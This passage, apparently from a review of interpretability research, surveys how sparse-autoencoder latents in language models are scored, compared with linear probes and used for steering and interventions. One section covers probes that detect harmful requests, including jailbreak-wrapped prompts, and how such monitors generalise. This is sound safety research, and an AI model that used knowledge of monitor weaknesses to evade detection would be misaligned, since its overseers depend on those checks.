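A rater looked at samples from across each unit's range of activity, from barely active to its maximum, and scored how confident, specific and consistent an interpretation he could give. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The median for latents, taken over samples at each level of activity, was 12. The gap is large, but it rests on one rater, who had helped write the study.

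Claude did the same job on a larger scale. It wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for latents than for neurons. It also used the descriptions to distinguish the next tokens a unit makes more likely from random ones, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The second test is stronger evidence because it is independent of the SAE's training.

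### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, which have several layers. They used the scoring method of Bills and colleagues, and published the results for the first five latents in one dictionary, in the order in which they happened to be stored:

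| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| the number "5", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

These examples are typical of latents in 2023. The descriptions sound sensible, but most predict activity only moderately well, and one is worse than no description at all. On average, the latents still scored well above random directions, the coordinates of the residual stream, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). Their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they were hardly better than any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested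 that later latents may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

Comparing SAE features with MLP neurons is a harder test than comparing them with the coordinates of the residual stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use that Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

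The latents were far more abstract than those from the one-layer model. The best-known one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent, on average, on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in every other language tested, including Russian, Korean, Greek and Vietnamese. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

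Another latent responds to errors in computer code. Templeton and colleagues first saw it activate on a misspelled variable name in Python. In further tests, it also activated on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on typing errors in English prose. A third latent responds to the names of functions that add numbers, even when a function adds only by calling another one that does. This is much more specific than anything in the 2023 studies.

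To test whether the latents were just neurons from earlier layers showing up in the residual stream, Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE and computed their correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, though a small group of neurons could still carry the same information. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activity. The latents scored significantly higher.

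The dictionaries also lacked latents for some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got a latent depended mostly on how often it appeared. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if it appeared slightly less than once per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of latents that ever activate (about 12 million in the largest SAE). By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion such latents to have the same chance.

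A reconstruction can contain information that no single latent represents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Somebody searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the city.

### Other ways to score a description

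Simulation scoring is slow and expensive because a language model must predict the latent's activation on every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published cheaper tests. It estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. In detection, a language model reads a latent's description and picks out which of several whole passages should activate the latent. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether the latent should activate on them. Scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.61 with the older simulation scores.

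EleutherAI illustrates how descriptions can go wrong with a latent that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description can be too broad ("the word 'stop'") or too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"), and the passages used for scoring determine which of the two scores better.

Suppose there are ten passages of 64 tokens. Five of them activate the latent, once each and at equal strength: three contain "don't stop" and two contain "won't stop". Now take two versions of the other five. In one they are random passages without the word "stop", and in the other each contains a phrase like "bus stop". If the language model applies every description perfectly, the scores are:

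| Description | Simulation, random passages | Simulation, "bus stop" passages | Detection, random passages | Detection, "bus stop" passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.70 | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

(The detection figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages. With 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, as in EleutherAI's tests, always answering "yes" would be right 71% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.)

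The broad description gets a perfect score on both tests against random passages, beating the narrow one, but comes last on both against the harder passages. Random passages are the usual choice, so automated scoring tends to give overly broad descriptions high scores. EleutherAI expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. It experimented with taking the harder passages from latents with similar directions.

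Newer measures are meant to catch other errors. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure called purity, which checks whether a latent's strongest activity occurs only on the concept in question. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests the reverse, whether text that fits the description reliably activates the latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses no description and has a language model spot the intruder among a latent's examples, much as Faruqui and colleagues had human judges do for word vectors.

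### How strong examples flatter a unit

As in the toy networks, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can hide its other meanings, so Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of activity. Latents have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model uses weak activity to represent loosely related ideas or whether the SAE had failed to separate them.

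The choice of examples also affects the description. EleutherAI found that descriptions written only from the examples that activate a latent most strongly were too narrow. They did worse across the full range of activation strengths than descriptions written from a spread of examples. For polysemantic neurons, a single description may be the wrong goal. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the passages that activate a neuron, groups them by meaning, and describes each group separately.

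To measure how misleading a high score can be, Huang and colleagues took 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and wrote new sentences to fit each description. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't go with a better result on the new sentences (the correlation was −0.1).

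They also explain how this can happen. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score will only suffer if "2001" turns up in one of the five random passages. If a share $p$ of passages contain it, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the faulty description gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues audited only neurons, but the same calculation applies to a latent scored the same way.

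A good way to check a latent's description is to have a language model write sentences that fit it and see whether they activate the latent. EleutherAI did this for 300 descriptions, with ten examples each. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, no example activated the latent, either because the description left out necessary context or because the model wrote poor examples. Templeton and colleagues wanted to measure the same thing for Claude's latents, but found it hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and made only spot checks.

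### How far to trust the scores

By 2026 researchers were testing the scoring methods. Van der Ben and colleagues scored latents from two models while changing one thing at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description, and the description's wording. On every measure, these choices together affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

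To see whether a score says anything lasting about a latent, they computed

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the "between" variance comes from stable differences among latents and the "within" variance from the same latent scoring differently under different conditions. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. When they drew new examples from the same text, simulation scored about zero. Detection was the most stable measure overall, but still only managed 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and rewording a description without changing its meaning was enough to upset it.

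As a result, a list of a dictionary's ten most interpretable latents is close to random. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict. Averages were more stable. On the smaller model, average detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four quite different bodies of text. The 2023 and 2024 comparisons between latents and neurons used averages over random samples, so they are less affected by this problem than claims about individual latents or about small differences between two kinds of SAE.

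Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different flaw in the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish latents and their descriptions. The site cuts its passages so that the strongest token usually falls in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, and never reads the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did read it had 0.838. (Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code.)

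The data from Bills and colleagues have a similar weakness, because each neuron's strongest passages come first in the file. On 400 of the neurons, a rule that predicts activity only on the first five passages scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published predictions scored 0.160.

A high score on these fuzzing items is poor evidence of a good description, because the middle-token rule gets most of them right without one. The results don't show that the language models used this rule, and they rarely made the same mistake on the few items where it gave the wrong answer. Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best score that a rule can get without the description, and shuffling the descriptions among latents to see how far the score falls. On passages cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions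 therefore carry information about when latents are active, but a score of 0.331 means they are far from a full account.

### What a latent responds to and what it does

All of these scores are based on the text that activates a unit, but the model might not use the unit, or might use it for something the text doesn't suggest. EleutherAI found a latent in a small model that was active on various function words and punctuation marks, and a language model could find no pattern in them. Yet the latent had a clear effect on the output, making "she", "her" and "herself" more likely. A test based on activating text would have rated this latent as uninterpretable.

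Bills and colleagues had proposed a score that accounts for a neuron's effect on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the activity predicted from its description, then compared the resulting change in GPT-2's output with the change from fixing the neuron at its average. The score took too much computation for regular use, so they relied on correlation. Huang and colleagues tested effects more directly. For a neuron described as responding to years, they could give GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is", swap in the neuron's activity from a prompt with another year, and see whether the answer changed to match. In such tests, they found no evidence that the best-described neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

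Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classify latents from the weights alone, without any text. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-token scores, which gives the tokens that the latent promotes. If the top tokens are closely related, such as "cold", "frozen" and "refrigerated", they count the latent as semantic. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed, although that figure depends on the thresholds they chose. They checked the method by setting latents to zero. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the layer, zeroing a semantic latent changed the score of its main token more than zeroing a comparable latent that had failed the test.

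The other latents may still be useful. Liu and Deng also calculate how a latent changes the queries in the next layer's attention block and which tokens that block attends to. A latent could have an important effect on attention without promoting any recognisable group of words, and a description based on activating text would not capture that effect.

The most demanding current schemes test several parts of an interpretation at once. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an AI agent proposes linked descriptions of what activates a latent, what the latent does to the output and what function connects the two, then revises them over several rounds. The input description must score at least 0.8 both for covering text that activates the latent and for excluding borderline text that doesn't. The other two descriptions have their own pass marks, and an interpretation succeeds only if all three pass.

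## Tests against probes and simple baselines

A latent can have a good description and still not be useful. Several groups have therefore compared dictionaries with simpler methods on tasks that both can do, such as detecting a concept in text or making a model write about it. The dictionaries mostly scored lower, often against older methods that need far less compute. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, because in nearly all of these tests someone had chosen and labelled the concept beforehand.

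### Probes that use only a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe can draw on every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't tell anyone which neurons carry the concept. A $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ of them:

$$p(\text{concept} \mid a) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i + b\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $S$ is the set of neurons the probe uses. With $k = 1$, the probe tests whether a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. Choosing $S$ is hard because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. Researchers therefore usually start from the neurons whose average activity differs most between examples with the concept and examples without it.

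For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained such probes for over 100 features on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers they found single neurons that were active almost only on French text, on code in the language Go, or on US patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%.

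Bricken and colleagues found hardly any Arabic in the text that most strongly activated their model's neurons. The models differ, but so do the search methods. Searching with labelled French text leads directly to a French neuron that someone browsing thousands of neurons could easily miss.

The early layers looked quite different when Gurnee and colleagues probed them for 21 compound terms, such as "social security". Many neurons seemed to detect one term almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The summed activity of three of these neurons still separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because few other phrases activated all three. Superposition in a real model would produce this pattern.

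A probe may need several neurons even without superposition. A model might have one neuron for footballers, another for baseball players and so on, and no neuron for athletes in general. A probe for "athlete" would then do badly with one neuron and well with several. The labelled examples can also mislead. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it, and most of the rest was section headings.

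The same method works on a dictionary, using the activity of latents instead of neurons. If latents are closer to the model's own concepts than neurons are, a few of them should be enough for most tasks. A probe restricted to a few relevant concepts should also be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks to compare SAE probes with other methods. The tasks ranged from easy ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to subtle ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and saved the activation vector at the last token. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The competing methods,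 which used the whole vector, were ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

The score was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). Kantamneni and colleagues chose from a "quiver" of methods as a practitioner would, picking the one with the best AUC on validation data and using it on the test data. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the quiver improved the test AUC. This avoided the bias towards SAEs that would come from trying many of them and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

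With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. (A new method can lower the result because it sometimes wins on the validation data by luck.) Few people would have expected SAEs to help much here, so the researchers also made the tasks harder:

| Difficulty | What they changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
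| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain |
| Imbalance | positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | no average gain |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | no average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | test texts in another language, altered names and similar changes, on 8 datasets | often worse than logistic regression |

The practitioner picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets under some of these conditions, so the SAEs had their chances.

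In one of the shifted tasks, a sensible latent failed. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, where the phrase didn't activate it at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did work across languages, but nobody could have told from the description whether this one would. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model discard the probe's less relevant latents, but that raised the AUC by only 0.024, far less than the shift had lowered it.

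Weaker baselines may explain why others had reported better results. In 2024 a group at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's highest activity over the whole text instead of its activity on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token, and when they could also learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had also pooled across tokens, but it took the highest value of each coordinate of the activation vector, which makes little sense because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning.

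*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues against explaining every disagreement this way. Studies that favour SAE classifiers also use different latents, classifiers and datasets from the others, so both sets of results can be correct.

Newer SAEs may do a little better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and saw a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. On artificial data whose true features are known, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.974 for linear probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE, so noisy labels don't explain the gap between probes and SAEs.

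### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, published a similar test in 2025. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, a task they chose because it matters in practice and because they thought SAEs might have an advantage.

The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The researchers wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into complying. They also wrote harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used requests from other sources, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful. A probe that had learned quirks of the 4,046 training examples should have done poorly on this test.

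The sparse SAE probes picked up such quirks and the ordinary linear probe did not, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. The SAEs had not been trained on real conversations with a chatbot, so the team trained them further on some, which closed about half the gap.

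Part of the problem was that the original SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, its AUC fell by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so a test on familiar data alone would have missed most of the loss. From an AUC of 0.999, a drop of 0.048 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 20 pairs instead of 1 in 1,000.

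The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. Early on, one of the best latents for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data before making the comparison. The linear probe then beat the SAEs with a near-perfect score, to which the fix presumably contributed.

After this negative result and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, its leader argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) for choosing methods by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks and abandoning the goal of complete reverse-engineering.

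### AxBench: detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting a concept and steering a model towards it. For each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, the study took 500 concepts from published descriptions of that layer's SAE latents. A language model then wrote labelled examples. The test set included hard cases in which a related word appears in a different sense.

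For steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
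|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average vectors of positive and negative examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best latent according to the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Latent that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |

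The SAEs do poorly at detection mostly because latents are badly matched to concepts. Choosing the latent with labelled examples closes 90% of the gap to the top method. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automated descriptions, which can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". However, the improvement from labelled examples is less impressive when compared with the score for counting words. Word counting uses nothing from inside the model, so much of the task must be solvable from vocabulary alone.

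The linear probe detects concepts far better than the SAE latents do, but it is worse at steering the model. Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept doesn't improve their steering. The direction that best separates examples with a concept from those without it may not make the model produce that concept. Prompting steers much better than either method, which is unsurprising in models trained to follow instructions.

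Later work narrows the steering gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated descriptions with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

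That comparison favors the latents. The LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' original concepts, and prompting also did better on the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the concepts that their latents handled best, whereas AxBench used a random sample. Their results show that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it contains one for any concept a user might want.

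### What a failure on a known concept implies

Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes trained without labels, which helps explain these losses. SAE training sets each latent's direction without reference to the concept being tested, whereas supervised training optimizes a probe's direction for the task.

Suppose the positive and negative examples form two round clouds in the activation space, with their centres four standard deviations apart. The best direction runs from one centre to the other. A direction whose cosine similarity with it is $c$ has an AUC of

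$$\Phi\big(4c/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best direction scores 0.998, one with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.988, and one with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.921. A latent for a neighbouring concept can therefore look quite good and still lose every time.

A sparse dictionary can lose to a probe even if it represents the model's own concept perfectly. A commenter in an online discussion of the DeepMind results imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always agrees with what the dataset's creators call harmful. A probe learns the creators' version because it is trained on their labels. A dictionary would find the model's version and score worse, even though interpretability is supposed to uncover the model's version.

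Marks objected more broadly that even a flawless dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false even if the SAE is good. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a score close to the probe's, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

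The reconstruction test supports Nanda on one point, because losing relevant information is a fault in the dictionary whatever the model's concepts are. It doesn't settle the rest, and Smith and colleagues list several other explanations they can't rule out. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, the dictionary may lack some of the latents it needs, or it may represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones.

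On this evidence, a linear probe is a better choice than a sparse dictionary for monitoring a danger that people can already name and give examples of. When a dictionary fails to capture a concept, that isn't evidence that the model lacks it, because a probe may still detect it in the same activations. The failure also doesn't show that the dictionary's other latents are meaningless.

### Known and unknown concepts

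In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the best case for SAEs while accepting most of these results. They point out that probing and steering both begin with a concept that somebody has specified. In other research, the goal is to find the concept, such as what makes readers click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. A probe can only confirm an answer that someone already suspects, as Yun and colleagues had argued, while a dictionary gives the researcher thousands of candidates from which to pick those that fit.

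Peng and colleagues count surprise as an "unknown" concept if the researcher didn't know that it predicts clicks, even if surprise itself is familiar.

They also argue that a latent can be useful for discovery even if it is too inaccurate for detection. A latent that misses half of the texts expressing surprise is a poor detector, but it may still lead a researcher to consider surprise. The researcher can then label the texts for surprise directly and test whether those labels predict clicks, without using the latent. A false lead takes some time to check, but it doesn't have to end up in the results.

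This explains the pattern of wins and losses well, but the losses still matter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some people think the most important problems involve known concepts. Many researchers had also hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, not just a source of leads, and such a list should have done well at detection too.

The two kinds of task also overlap more than they seem to, because a probe can lead to concepts that nobody has labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues had a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, and one of the best latents for the task responded mainly to full stops. They found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, a feature nobody had labelled. Their ordinary logistic regression would have led them to the same fault in the dataset, because punctuation activated it most strongly when they ran it on 2.8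 million tokens of other text.

They found something similar with CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often disagreed with the labels and was often right. When three language models voted on a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On sentences with wrong labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the researchers could also have come to suspect the labels by using logistic regression, even though it was trained on them.

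A probe can reveal an unnamed concept if the concept correlates with something people have labelled. The probe gives a single direction, which may blend several causes that a sparse dictionary can list separately. It cannot find a distinction in the model's activity that correlates with no label people have collected.

### When discovery is the task

The fairest test of this argument is to compare how well the methods make discoveries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a collection of texts predicts some outcome. The method trains an SAE on embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text, and uses a statistical model to choose the latents that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate each latent with texts that don't, and writes a hypothesis. One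 hypothesis was that headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks.

Movva and colleagues report that the method beat its competitors by at least 0.06 in F1 on artificial datasets with known answers. On real headlines and US congressional speeches, it also produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, which included topic models, counts of short phrases and asking a language model directly. Human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The method also did better with the SAE than when it used coordinates of the embeddings instead, so the dictionary itself made a difference. The same researchers led both this study and the position paper, but they used real baselines, which most earlier demonstrations of SAEs did not.

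A hypothesis that predicts an outcome may still be uninteresting. For instance, if one party's speeches are more often about farming, every latent related to farming will predict the party. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for such factors when choosing latents.

HypotheSAEs soon lost its lead over other methods. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, a system in which language models propose hypotheses and test them against data. ExperiGen found more valid hypotheses than HypotheSAEs at every dataset size, and its compute use grew at a similar rate as the datasets got larger. Dictionaries are still useful for discovery, but methods that don't use activations now compete with them there too.

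Another kind of discovery is comparing two collections of text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) calculate the share of documents in each collection that activate each latent at least once. They keep up to 200 latents with the largest differences, all above three percentage points, and have a language model turn the list into distinct hypotheses. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the project, reports that Grok 4 is more careful to state its assumptions than other leading models are. Smith and Nanda, who also co-wrote the DeepMind study, supervised the work, so their doubts about SAEs evidently didn't extend to this use.

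Such lists need checking on new documents because some of the differences may be due to chance. If a latent is active in half of all documents in both collections, samples of 1,000 documents from each will differ by at least three percentage points about 18% of the time, and a dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents. The check is simple because one can count, without the SAE, how often each model states its assumptions.

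The findings of these studies are about texts. Jiang and colleagues used the SAE of a separate model that reads Grok 4's answers, so they could make their comparison without access to Grok 4's activations. Success with collections of text is only indirect evidence that dictionaries can find an unexpected concept inside the model under study.

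## Intervening on features and tracing circuits

To find out whether a model uses what a latent represents, researchers change the latent's activation and check whether the output changes. The text that activates a latent can't show this, because a latent might be active on every mention of California without any later layer depending on it.

In an intervention, the researcher runs the model on an input $x$, overwrites some internal quantity $a$ partway through, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The effect is the change in some number $m$ that depends on the output, such as how much likelier "are" is than "is" after "The teachers":

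$$\text{effect} = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')\big) - m(x)$$

Setting latent $i$ to a new strength $c$ means adding $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ to the activation vector. This leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Steering sets $c$ unusually high or low, ablation sets it to zero or the latent's average, and an interchange intervention sets it to the latent's value on a different input.

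### Steering and ablating single latents

Templeton and colleagues held Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held a latent for transport infrastructure at five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. They had labelled both latents using only text that activated them, and they steered the model in contexts where the latents had been inactive, so the results tested the labels.

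Setting the latent for errors in code to a large positive value made Claude predict an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value on code with a bug made Claude predict what the code would have printed without the bug. In one case Claude also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range. Steering shows what a direction can do when strongly amplified, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the latent when it answers an ordinary question. AxBench also showed that directions found by other means can steer a model, sometimes better.

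Ablation is better suited to that because it removes a latent that is already active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the probability of the right answer, Sacramento, fell relative to that of Albany. The five largest effects came from latents for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are the concepts a person would use to get from the player to the city.

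Looking at the most active latents would not have revealed this, because the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activity, the California one 97th and the Los Angeles one 162nd. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles did not. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents represented only the input or the output.

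Ablating every latent separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from the slope of $m$ with respect to the activation vector:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\;\big(\nabla_x m \cdot d_i\big)$$

One backward pass through the model gives this number for every latent in the layer. In these examples, its correlation with the real effect of ablation was 0.8.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

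A latent can affect the output without isolating a concept. An intervention meant to change a city's continent might also change its language and time zone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure this. To test a proposed set of latents for "continent", the researchers run Llama 2 7B on prompts about Paris and replace those latents' values with the ones from a sentence about Tokyo. The model's answer for Paris's continent should change from Europe to Asia, but its answer for the language spoken there should still be French.

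The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the second city's. The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

An intervention that changes nothing would have an Iso of 1 and a Cause near 0, for a final score of about 50%, provided the model answers every question correctly to begin with. The scores below are averages over cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations:

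| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected coordinates of the residual stream | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |

DAS performs the swap many times on training examples and adjusts a set of directions until the swap produces the right answers, so it trains on the kind of intervention that the benchmark uses. The SAE was trained without these interventions, and Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier to pick its latents by correlation. Any information lost in the SAE's reconstruction also counted against it. Even so, a score just below 50% is poor.

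Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, gave SAEs a better chance by choosing latents according to how well the swaps worked. They used four public SAEs to try to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. At layer 1, DAS scored about 95%, the coordinates of the residual stream just over 70%, OpenAI's TopK SAE 73%, and the other three SAEs between 43% and 59%. Those three also lost much of GPT-2's knowledge of the cities. When their reconstructions replaced the real activations, with no latents changed, the model answered at most 67% of the questions correctly.

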